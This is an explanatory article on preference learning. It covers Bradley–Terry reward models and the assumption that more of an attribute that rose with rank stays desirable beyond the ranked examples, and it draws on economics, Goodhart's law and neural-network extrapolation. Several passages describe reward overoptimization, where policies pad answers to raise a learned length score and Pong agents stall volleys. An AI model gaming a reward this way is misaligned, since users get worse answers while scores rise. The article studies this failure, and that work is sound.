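# The assumption that more of whatever distinguished better examples is wanted

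## Learning what people want from ranked examples

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their judgements that some examples are better than others. A person might pick the better of two answers to a question, or rank several attempts by a robot from worst to best. A learning algorithm then finds a numerical score that rises with the person's ranking, and further training uses that score to produce new behaviour. The new behaviour often goes further than any of the examples did. An answer may be longer than the longest one people saw, or a robot may be faster than in its fastest ranked attempt. People may not want this, even if they ranked the examples accurately. The more-is-better assumption is that whatever rose with rank among the examples stays desirable in larger amounts than any example showed.

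### Why people compare examples instead of stating a goal

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to repeat behaviour that earns a high number from a rule called the reward function. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score. For most things people care about, nobody has such a rule, and it is hard to see how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear which function. An engineer can write a rough approximation, but the robot may then maximise it without doing what the engineer intended.

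In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attribute part of the difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of their goal. They propose learning what to achieve from the user's feedback and, separately, how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The proposal depends on their stated assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, but think it holds again if the user also wants an explanation.

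A person can convey a goal without writing it down by demonstrating the task, but Christiano and colleagues point out that this is little help with a robot that has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. A person can also score examples, but it is hard to do so consistently. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that an evaluator cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably say which of two responses is better. Christiano and colleagues found the same with short video clips of simulated robots. In their robot tasks, a system that learned to predict comparisons also did much better than one that learned to predict scores, even when a program replaced the human and supplied exact scores. In Atari video games, neither approach was consistently better.

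Comparisons are also quick to make. The contractors in that project took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair of clips. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour with no obvious reward function.

Comparisons sacrifice detail. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method that made this kind of training famous, treats human judgements as a stand-in for an objective that nobody can write out in full. They are a limited stand-in because, as Lambert notes in the chapter on preference data, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer shown may be wrong. Some early language-model projects asked people how strongly they preferred an answer, on an eight-step scale, but kept only the choice itself for training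 the reward model.

### Attributes and the observed range

An attribute is a measurable property of an example, such as the length of an answer or the speed of a robot. Ranked examples differ in many attributes at once, and the person who ranks them usually names none of them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, distinguish the qualities people perceive in an answer, such as helpfulness or creativity, from features a program can count, such as length or formatting. They studied 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people who had filled in a survey about the qualities they cared about. The survey never mentioned length, but length was one of the countable features that tracked the ratings at least as closely as text-based measures of the surveyed qualities did.

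The observed range of an attribute is the span of its values in the ranked examples. Suppose a reader asks a question, receives three answers of 50, 100 and 150 words, and ranks the longest best and the shortest worst. The observed range of length is then 50 to 150 words. These lengths are ordinary for a chatbot's answer; the median in Chen and colleagues' data was 57 words. Suppose also that length is the only attribute available to the learning system. In practice, a longer answer usually also contains more facts, examples and hedging, but this simplification makes the arithmetic easy enough to do by hand.

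### The Bradley–Terry model

A pairwise comparison is a judgement between two examples. The reader's ranking contains three of them: 150 words beats 100, 100 beats 50, and 150 beats 50. To learn from such judgements, a system needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Give each item *i* a score *r*ᵢ. The Bradley–Terry model then sets the probability that a person prefers item *i* to item *j* at

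$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where} \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that the stronger one wins. That chance rises as the gap widens but never reaches 1.

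If each answer's score is its word count divided by 50, the 50-, 100- and 150-word answers score 1, 2 and 3. The scores of the 150-word and 100-word answers differ by 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the longer answer wins about 73% of the time. The prediction is the same for the 100-word answer against the 50-word answer. The scores of the 150-word and 50-word answers differ by 2, which raises the longer answer's chance of winning to about 88%.

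The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave all three probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 does not mean "good" in any absolute sense. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, make the general point that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward.

### Fitting a reward model

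The system has to infer the rule "words divided by 50" from the comparisons. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an example and returns a score. Training adjusts it until preferred examples score higher than rejected ones. The standard criterion is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that would have made people's actual choices as probable as possible.

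In the length example, let the score be *w* × (words ÷ 50), where *w* is an unknown weight. If *w* is zero, length has no effect on the score, and the chance of seeing all three of the reader's choices is one in eight, or 0.125. With *w* = 1, the chance is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.47. With *w* = −1, meaning shorter is better, it falls below 0.01. A positive weight therefore fits the reader's choices better than a zero or negative one.

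Raising the weight *w* from 1 to 2 increases the chance of all three choices to about 0.76. The chance keeps rising towards certainty as the weight grows, because all three choices favour the longer answer and so give no evidence that anything besides length matters. The weight settles at a finite value when readers disagree. If 73 of 100 readers prefer the 150-word answer to the 100-word one, and the other pairs show matching splits, the best-fitting weight is close to 1. Christiano and colleagues built some doubt into their model directly by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, on the grounds that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the right choice is obvious.

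The same procedure handles many attributes at once. When the score is a weighted sum of attributes, as Liu and colleagues show, maximum likelihood turns into logistic regression on the differences between the preferred example and the rejected one. An attribute that the winners had more of tends to get a positive weight. For language models the practice is less transparent. Engineers typically take an existing language model and attach a small output layer that returns one number for a whole answer. They then adjust the network to reduce the quantity

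$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big),$$

averaged over all the comparisons. The network receives text, with no list of attributes, and whatever it uses to tell winners from losers is buried in its parameters.

### From scores to behaviour

A reward model scores the behaviour that another system, the policy, chooses. Given a situation, the policy assigns probabilities to the possible next actions or, in a chatbot, to the possible answers. Policy optimisation means generating behaviour, scoring it with the reward model, and changing the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

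The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, for language models. Lambert describes the basic method as training a model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences, fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against that reward model. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. By late 2026 it is one of several methods used to turn a raw language model into an assistant, alongside training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It is used mainly for style and the preferences that are hardest to quantify.

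The other main use is robot learning from ranked demonstrations. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) started from a set of attempts at a task, ordered from worst to best, all of which could be poor. They fitted a reward to the ordering with a Bradley–Terry loss and used that reward to train a policy. Their stated aim was to find features that correlate with rank and extrapolate them beyond the best attempt in the set. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm in much the same way, except that an AI model that interprets images supplies the judgements. It uses Bradley–Terry for pairs and the related Plackett–Luce model for rankings of larger groups.

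In both uses, extrapolation becomes a problem at policy optimisation. Researchers fit the reward model to examples like the ones people saw, and they can check it by setting some comparisons aside and counting how often it agrees with the human choice. A model that gives a 150-word answer a higher score than a 100-word one will pass. Optimisation then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, even if it is unlike the examples people saw. In the simplest version, best-of-*N* sampling, a system draws *N* answers and keeps the one with the top score. If the reward is the number of words divided by 50, it keeps the longest answer every time.

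Liu and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from one distribution of answers, while the optimised policy produces another, which may include answers that were rare or absent in the original comparisons. The reward model's accuracy on the old distribution therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new one. According to Rawat, comparisons can in principle determine reward differences only over the range of examples they cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, advises reading the Bradley–Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

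In an early case involving the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues tested training with only comparisons collected at the beginning, instead of throughout as they normally did. The learned reward captured only part of what matters in the game. Some of the resulting players avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley could repeat indefinitely. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy changes. This is sensible advice because new comparisons cover the policy's new behavior, but it requires people to keep making them.

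Engineers also restrain the policy directly. The common method subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \tau \times \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference}).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rawat explains that the penalty keeps the policy out of regions where the reward model is unreliable.

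The strength of this restraint depends on τ. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by *e* raised to the power of reward ÷ τ, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A 1,000-word answer scores 20 under the length rule, 17 points more than the 150-word answer. With τ = 1, optimisation multiplies the odds of the 1,000-word answer against the 150-word answer by *e*¹⁷, about 24 million. With τ = 5, the factor is about 30. The heavier penalty makes very long answers much rarer, but at any positive τ optimisation still raises the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one.

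Under the same rule, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the 1,000-word answer would beat the 150-word answer more than 99.9999% of the time. But no reader in the example has seen a 1,000-word answer. One reader preferred 150 words to 100, and 100 to 50, and it is unclear what, if anything, those preferences show about an answer of 1,000 words.

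## What the assumption says, and what a ranking leaves undecided

The reader in the length example ranked answers of 50, 100 and 150 words from worst to best. Getting from that ranking to the claim that 1,000 words would be better still takes four premises:

1. Attribution: the attribute that rose with rank, here length, is what the reader cared about.
2. Continuation: the reader's preference for what they cared about keeps rising past the observed range.
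3. No offsetting cost: supplying more of it takes away nothing else that the reader values.
4. Stability: whatever held when the reader ranked the answers also holds in new situations.

If all four are true, the longer answer is better. But any one of them can be false while the other three are true. For example, the reader might be learning English and reading the answers aloud for practice.

Attribution to length fails if the learner wanted new vocabulary and the longer answers happened to contain more of it. Even if the learner would welcome any amount of new vocabulary, has no objection to long answers, and feels the same way about every topic, padding an answer to 1,000 words with repetition gives them nothing they wanted. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this kind of failure by splitting the learned reward into the true acceptability of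 an output and a spurious feature that happens to be favoured in the preference data. In its small example, the reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it lowers the share of outputs people would accept.

Continuation fails if the learner does want practice and length measures it perfectly, but 200 words is enough for one sitting. The premise of no offsetting cost fails if the learner would read aloud all day, but the system makes more grammatical mistakes the longer it writes. Stability fails if the other premises hold at home, where the learner did the ranking, but the learner then asks the same system which platform a train leaves from and needs only a short answer.

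One learner might turn down a 1,000-word answer because they have had enough practice, and another because they dislike its grammar mistakes, so an engineer could not tell why from their choices alone. The reason matters because fixing the grammar would make long answers welcome only to the second learner.

### Three scores that fit the ranking equally well

No ranking of the three short answers can establish continuation. Three ways of scoring an answer of *x* words show why. All three give *x*/50 up to 200 words. Beyond that, the rising score is still *x*/50, the level score stays at 4, and the falling score is (400 − *x*)/50, so it drops as fast as it rose.

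All three give the 50-, 100- and 150-word answers scores of 1, 2 and 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the likelihood of a set of choices is

$$L(r) = \prod_{k} \sigma\big(r(\text{winner}_k) - r(\text{loser}_k)\big),$$

where *k* runs over the comparisons. This formula uses the score *r* only at the lengths that people compared. Two scores that agree at those lengths therefore have the same likelihood, however much they differ elsewhere. For the reader's three choices it is about 0.47 under the rising, level and falling scores alike. If a million more readers compared the same three lengths, the likelihoods would change but would still be identical to one another.

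The scores disagree about the answer nobody saw:

| Score | At 150 words | At 1,000 words | Predicted chance that 1,000 words beats 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 3 | 20 | over 99.9999% |
| Level | 3 | 4 | 73% |
| Falling | 3 | −12 | about 3 in 10 million |

These three scores are only examples. For any probability *p* between 0 and 1, setting the score of the 1,000-word answer to 3 + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) makes the model predict that it beats the 150-word answer with probability *p*, without changing the fit to the reader's choices. In Bayesian terms, the data leave the odds between any two of these scores unchanged. Seeing the ranking therefore shouldn't change what someone believes about 1,000-word answers, unless they already thought that the two questions were connected.

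Under the level score, a 1,000-word answer beats a 150-word one 73% of the time, but only because it includes the useful stretch between 150 and 200 words. Against a 200-word answer, it wins half the time. So if researchers tested 1,000 words against 150 and the longer answer won comfortably, they still wouldn't know whether the last 800 words had helped.

### What further comparisons would settle

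The problem lies in which answers people compared. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that if people choose by a Bradley–Terry-type rule and the data cover every possible pair of behaviours, the choice probabilities determine the total reward of each behaviour, up to a constant added to all of them. In the length example, even one new comparison between answers of 1,000 and 150 words would be very informative, because a win for the longer answer is about three million times as likely under the rising score as under the falling score. Telling the rising score from the level score would take more comparisons. If ten readers all chose the longer answer, their choices would favour the rising score by about 23 to 1. Even then, the score of a 5,000-word answer would be as uncertain as that of the 1,000-word answer was before the new comparisons.

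*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that several reward functions can fit the same data, even unlimited data, and that this is harmless when they all lead to the same outcome. Here the three scores lead to different outcomes. Given candidates of 150, 200 and 1,000 words, a system using the rising score picks the 1,000-word candidate, one using the falling score picks the 200-word candidate, and one using the level score has a tie between those two.

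Trained reward models show the same pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 of them and found that they performed about equally well on data like their training examples but diverged on other data. Models agreed less when they came from different pretraining seeds, the random starting points for the general language training that comes before any learning from preferences. The seed affected how the models ranked unfamiliar answers, even though it has nothing to do with what people want.

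The economists Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) study a more general form of the problem in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*. An experimenter, Alice, asks a subject, Bob, to choose from one pair of options after another. They show that Alice can eventually recover Bob's preference if her options spread densely over everything she wants to know about and she restricts in advance the kinds of preference she will consider. If she leaves out a region, she generally can't learn what Bob thinks of it from his choices elsewhere.

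In one of their examples, the options are numbers from 0 to 1 and Bob always prefers the larger, but Alice never offers him zero. His choices therefore can't rule out a preference that falls as the numbers approach zero and then jumps back up at zero itself, so that zero ties for best. Alice may find such a preference silly, but she can't exclude it by offering him more pairs without zero.

An earlier version, *Preference Identification* (2018), restored learnability by requiring every candidate preference to be monotone, meaning that it never ranks less above more. The three economists consider this sensible for money or ordinary consumption but unreasonable for things like school places, because it would force everyone to agree on which schools are better. Monotonicity would settle the length example, since 1,000 words could not then be worse than 150. But it would rule out the falling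 score by assumption, without teaching us anything new about the reader.

### How economists define "more is better"

Economists usually state their version of the assumption openly. Oregon State University's *Preference and Indifference Curves*, a chapter of an open textbook, lists "more is better" as one of three basic assumptions about consumers. The others are completeness, which means that a consumer can compare any two bundles of goods, and transitivity. According to the chapter, the most important results need only these two, but "life is much easier" with the third.

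The technical name for this assumption is monotonicity. A preference is weakly monotone if having more of one good, and no less of any other, is never worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* gives a strict form, in which the larger bundle is always better. The rising score meets both definitions, the level score meets only the weak one, and the falling score meets neither.

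Local non-satiation sounds similar but is a much weaker requirement. Border (2019), in *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand*, defines a satiation point as an option at least as good as every other option. A preference is locally non-satiated if every option has another arbitrarily close to it that the person strictly prefers. The better option may contain less of something.

Border's example is a person whose utility from *x* units of one good and *y* units of another is

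$$u(x, y) = y - (x - 1)^2.$$

Let *x* be slices of cake and *y* dollars. One slice and 10 dollars give a utility of 10. Three slices and 11 dollars give 11 − 4 = 7, so the person has more of both goods but is worse off. Yet the preference is locally non-satiated, because another cent always raises utility. The person with three slices would also be better off with slightly less cake.

Economists like the weaker condition because it ensures that a consumer's best affordable bundle uses up the whole budget, while assuming as little as possible about preferences. Jehle (2002) explains this purpose in *Question about local non satiation*, a reply to a student. The condition does not specify which goods the consumer wants more of.

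The usual defence of monotonicity is free disposal, the assumption that people can get rid of what they don't want at no cost. A Macmillan economics textbook acknowledges that the 1,437th jelly bean might make a person sick, but adds that people can save, trade or give away spare ones, so satiation points tend not to matter much in practice.

Border shows that for any locally non-satiated preference that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a monotone preference that leads to exactly the same purchases. One way to build it is to value each bundle at the best the person could do by discarding part of it. A shopper who has to pay for cake never buys a slice only to throw it away, so we can't tell from purchases whether a surplus slice would be useless or harmful.

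Border's construction turns the falling score into the level score. A reader who could discard 800 words of a 1,000-word answer without effort would be left with the 200 words they like best. But discarding words takes effort, because the reader has to find out which 200 are worth keeping. The passenger of a robot car that drives too fast can't discard the extra speed at all. Free disposal is a poor assumption for many of the attributes that learning systems extrapolate, though it is reasonable for jelly beans.

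A single-peaked preference rises to one ideal point and falls after it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) credits the name to work Duncan Black published in 1948. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) gives Black's definition, which allows either side of the peak to be empty, so a preference that only rises over the available options is also single-peaked. The falling score is single-peaked, with its ideal point at 200 words.

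If the reader's preference is single-peaked, the ideal length must be above 100 words, since otherwise 100 would have ranked above 150. It could be 120, inside the observed range, if the reader minds missing information more than extra words. It could also be 200 or 20,000.

### Linearity and transitivity

The more-is-better assumption can hold even if the score isn't a straight line. Suppose the score follows *x*/50 up to 150 words and 3 + ln(*x*/150) after that, so that returns diminish. A 1,000-word answer then gets about 4.9, instead of the 20 it would get under *x*/50 throughout. Best-of-*N* sampling would still choose the longest answer every time. The shape matters more when there is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With the penalty weight τ set to 1, optimisation multiplies the odds of a 1,000-word answer against a 150-word one by about 7 under this score, compared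 with about 24 million under the straight-line score.

Linearity is a stronger assumption, and it makes learning look easy. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random constraint from a comparison halves, on average, the set of possible weightings. By its formula, seven such constraints are enough to eliminate 99% of the weightings, though the paper notes that nobody can sample constraints this way in practice. Learning is fast here because a weight estimated inside the observed range applies everywhere outside it, so the linear formula already assumes that the trend continues.

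Transitivity does not support the assumption either. If 150 words beats 100 and 100 beats 50, then 150 beats 50, but nothing follows about 1,000 words, because no comparison in the chain includes that length. A longer chain could reach 1,000, with 200 beating 150, 250 beating 200, and so on, but each new link would assume, without checking, that the longer length is still better. Transitivity is consistent with the rising, level and falling scores alike.

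### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure when people optimise for it, whereas the more-is-better assumption is a claim about what people want, which may be false even if nobody optimises anything. For example, the assumption is false for a reader who would hate 1,000 words, even if the system never writes more than 150 and the reader has no reason to complain.

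*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish, two of which correspond closely to failed premises. In extremal Goodhart, the relation between measure and goal changes at extreme values, so the premise of continuation fails, as it does for a reader with the falling score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) connects this mechanism to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. In causal Goodhart, the measure accompanies the goal without producing it, so the premise of attribution fails. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with informative answers that tend to be long. A reward model learns to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better.

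Regressional Goodhart can occur even when all four premises hold. Suppose a reader wants as many correct facts as possible, and a program counts them with occasional errors. Choosing the answer with the highest count will favour answers whose facts the program overcounted, even though the reader does want more correct facts. The remaining mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves someone gaming the measure, which can also happen when people do want more.

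Pushing a measure up does not always do harm, either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies cases by what happens to the goal as the measure rises. If length is the measure and the reader's satisfaction is the goal, the three scores fall into different classes. The rising score shows no Goodhart effect, since length stays informative and satisfaction keeps growing. The level score is a benign case, because satisfaction is already at its maximum when length stops being informative. The falling score is a strong case, in which pushing length up drives satisfaction down without limit.

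The size of the measurement errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect when the discrepancy between measure and goal follows a normal distribution. When enormous discrepancies are common enough, and more common than enormous values of the goal, the highest-scoring options can be harmful. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the law as a useful warning, not a theorem about every reward model.

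### The case for continuing the trend

If a ranking can't show that more of a quality would still be better beyond the examples, a cautious designer might refuse to reward anything outside their range. The system could then do better than its best example only by combining the good parts of several. Brown and colleagues describe the same limit in older methods that learn from demonstrations. Those methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour appears nearly optimal, so a poor demonstrator produces a poor policy. A system that learns from a ranking can try to do better than its examples, but it needs a rule for scoring behaviour that nobody has ranked, and that rule has to come from outside the data.

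In some settings people can supply that rule with confidence. *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2008) gives an algorithm that may do substantially better than the expert it learns from. Brown and colleagues explain that its guarantee of outperforming the demonstrator depends on knowing in advance which features help and which hurt. Someone who knows that crashes are bad and finishing early is good can apply that knowledge well beyond the demonstrations. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the related point that monotonicity and similar properties let an observer infer preferences over many options from only a few choices.

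When nobody has such knowledge, continuing the trend is the simplest rule, and many neural networks do something like it by default. The rising score needs only a slope, and the ranking provides evidence about that. The level and falling scores also need a point where the reader's preference turns, and the data give no reason to choose 200 words over 170 or 5,000.

This argument is good for a short step but weak for a long one. Not knowing where a turning point lies isn't evidence that there is none. Suppose a reader's ideal length is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 1,100 words. The chance that the reader would still like a slightly longer answer is then 90% at 200 words, but 10% at 1,000. The rising, level and falling scores are also all higher at 200 words than at 150.

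How much there is to gain depends on the examples. Brown, Goo and Niekum proved that a learned policy is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator if

$$J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{demo}} > \epsilon_{\Phi} + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the demonstrations. On the right, ε<sub>Φ</sub> measures how differently the learned policy behaves from the best one, ‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub> is the learned reward's largest error in any situation, and γ is the discount applied to future rewards. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 raises the required gap by 2. The largest error may well occur in a situation that no demonstration reached, so rankings alone can't confirm that the condition holds. The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrations are poor, because they leave the most room for improvement.

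## Why learning systems continue a trend past their data

A reward model trained on comparisons of short answers will still score a 1,000-word answer, even though those comparisons don't determine what the score should be. The score depends partly on the kind of function the engineers chose to fit and partly on how training adjusts that function.

### Linear rewards

The simplest choice is a weighted sum of attributes:

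$$r(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

where each *x*ᵢ is the amount of one attribute and *w*ᵢ is its weight. One more unit of an attribute adds the same amount to the score however much of it there is already. With a weight of 1/50 per word, another 100 words add two points to a 50-word answer and two points to a 5,000-word answer. Any attribute with a positive weight can therefore raise the score without limit.

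A reward model can encourage padding even if it gives length very little weight. Suppose it gives one point per correct fact and 0.001 points per word, because longer answers were preferred slightly more often than their facts can explain. Between 50 and 150 words, length changes the score by only 0.1, so nobody checking the model on ordinary answers would notice. But a policy with no more correct facts to add can still gain a point for every 1,000 words of padding. Only something outside the reward stops it, such as a cap on length or the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

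Engineers can let the score curve by adding a squared term. If *u* is the number of words divided by 50, the score *au* − *bu*² peaks at *u* = *a*/2*b*. In the length example, 73 of 100 readers preferred 150 words to 100, and 73 preferred 100 to 50. Those equal steps give *b* = 0, so the score is a straight line again. If only 62 readers had preferred 150 words to 100, and 82 had preferred 150 to 50, the best fit would have been about 1.75*u* − 0.25*u*², which peaks at 175 words and falls steeply after that. A change of eleven votes in one comparison, with a matching change in another, therefore creates a peak just past the longest answer, where before there was none. The curved formula predicts a score at 1,000 words as definitely as the straight one does, with no more evidence.

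### Networks of ReLU units

Neural networks can fit almost any shape inside their data, so it might seem that they could do anything outside it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that one common kind does something quite specific. They studied plain layered networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

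$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

One or two such units are enough to write each of the three scores that fitted the reader's ranking equally well:

| Score for an answer of *x* words | As ReLU units |
|---|---|
| Rising | ReLU(*x*)/50 |
| Level after 200 words | ReLU(*x*)/50 − ReLU(*x* − 200)/50 |
| Falling after 200 words | ReLU(*x*)/50 − 2 × ReLU(*x* − 200)/50 |

The second unit outputs zero up to 200 words, then switches on and bends the line. In a network with one layer of such units, each unit can bend the score once. There are finitely many units, so beyond the last bend the score is a straight line.

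The network can represent all three scores, but nothing in its training would create a bend at 200 words. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight according to its effect on the error over the training examples. For answers of 50 to 150 words, the second unit always outputs zero, so changing its weights slightly does not affect the error, and training leaves them at their random starting values.

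That much follows from the architecture, and it would allow a network to bend many times before it straightened out. The theorem of Xu and colleagues is stronger. Take any direction *v* leading away from the origin, the point where every input is zero, and let *t* be the distance travelled along it. Then, for a further step *h*, the network's output *f* satisfies

$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v h \qquad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

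The slope β<sub>v</sub> depends on the training data and the direction, but not on the distance *t*. As *t* grows, the gap between the actual slope and β<sub>v</sub> shrinks at least as fast as 1/*t*. The proof covers two-layer networks trained on squared error, in an idealised setting where the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps.

The researchers tested ordinary finite networks, varying the depth, width, learning rate and batch size. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, often starting close to the edge of the training data.

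A straight continuation is wrong for most curved targets, and the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The square root has diminishing returns, so a line that keeps the last slope overshoots it. With suitable settings, the networks did extrapolate a sum of absolute values, which is straight along every direction from the origin.

The continued line can also fall. If the comparisons had included 300-word answers that lost to 200-word ones, the last slope in the data would point down, and a network that continued it would give 1,000 words a very low score. So these networks continue the *last* trend by default, which matches the more-is-better assumption when the examples run out while people's liking is still increasing. Unfortunately, that is exactly when someone would want a system to go beyond its best example.

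Even when the true preference is linear, a network may learn the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues proved that their networks recover a linear target if there is enough training data and it covers every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to one sign, or held one constant, the errors were much larger. They connect this to spurious correlations, as when every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, so the collection has no examples of camels elsewhere. Ranked answers may similarly lack examples with many words and few facts, which is the direction a policy moves in when it pads its answers.

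Xu and colleagues trained on numerical targets with squared error, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons with a logistic loss. A ReLU network is piecewise linear under either loss, but the theorem about how quickly it settles on a slope may not hold for reward models.

### Smoother units

Many transformers, the networks behind current language models, use smoother units such as the GELU, which multiplies its input *z* by the normal cumulative probability to give *z*Φ(*z*). The result grows almost linearly for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones. One might guess that a network of such units would keep rising on one side of its data and flatten on the other.

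*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with one layer of 64 units to compute *x*² for inputs from −3 to 3, then tested them from −6 to 6. Past the training data, a ReLU network continues at roughly the slope it had at the edge, which gives about 27 at *x* = 6, where the right answer is 36. The GELU network came closer over this range, but much farther out it was just as linear. It returned about 1,100 at *x* = 200 and 1,180 at *x* = −200, where the right answer is 40,000.

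The guess fails because a network combines units with positive input weights, whose outputs grow to the right, and units with negative input weights, whose outputs grow to the left. This network had 34 of the first kind and 30 of the second. Their combined slopes were +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, so the network's output rose in both directions. Across several widths and random starts, 14 of 15 trained networks behaved this way. In the exception, every input weight ended up positive, and the output became constant on the left.

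Sigmoid units flatten at both ends, so the output of a network made of them must eventually level off. In the same experiment, it levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in the training data was 9. Such a ceiling in a reward model would limit the damage, but it wouldn't show where people stop wanting more.

Rocha and colleagues distinguish two conditions for correct extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the true function, and the data must include every place where that function bends. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if it trains on only three of them, it won't continue with the other forty-seven. The falling score has only one bend, at 200 words, but the ranked answers stop at 150, so they don't include it.

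### When predictions drift back to a constant

Not every network continues a trend. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as images and texts became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a fixed value close to the best constant guess. This guess is the single prediction that, made for every input, would give the lowest average training loss. For a classifier, that means giving each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

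The experiments covered eight datasets and three losses, using image networks and a transformer for text. A small second model, trained to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, provided the measure of unfamiliarity. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the best constant, meaning the single prediction that would minimize average loss on the training data if given for every input.

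The researchers traced the effect to how signals pass through the network's layers. Training tunes the weights to patterns that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are fixed values that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the biases combined to produce something close to the best constant output.

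Falling back on constant predictions can make a system cautious. In one task, a network predicted the reward for each possible action, which was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for naming any one of them is −3.5, so a network that falls back on these constants will abstain. Kang and colleagues found that this worked surprisingly well on unfamiliar inputs.

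Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two patterns by identifying what limits an output's growth. A classifier's probabilities must add up to one. Many large networks also have normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals so that they can't grow indefinitely. In high dimensions, a strange input may activate very little of the network. A network that reads a few numbers and outputs an unbounded score, with no normalisation, has none of these limits, so its score continues along its last slope.

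### Large reward models

A reward model built from a language model falls between these cases. It reads text, which is high-dimensional, and its single output number has no fixed limits. In a typical transformer, however, normalisation comes just before the output layer. If *h* is the normalised signal and the score is *w* · *h* + *b*, then

$$r \le \|w\|\,\|h\| + b,$$

and since normalisation limits the size of *h*, the score has a ceiling. It can't give every extra word another fiftieth of a point forever. But the ceiling may be far above the score of any answer people compared, and the reward may still rise over the whole range of lengths that the policy can produce.

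The network also takes words as input, not length, and the input for a 1,000-word answer isn't the input for a 100-word answer multiplied by ten. The directions from the origin in the ReLU theorem therefore have no simple counterpart here.

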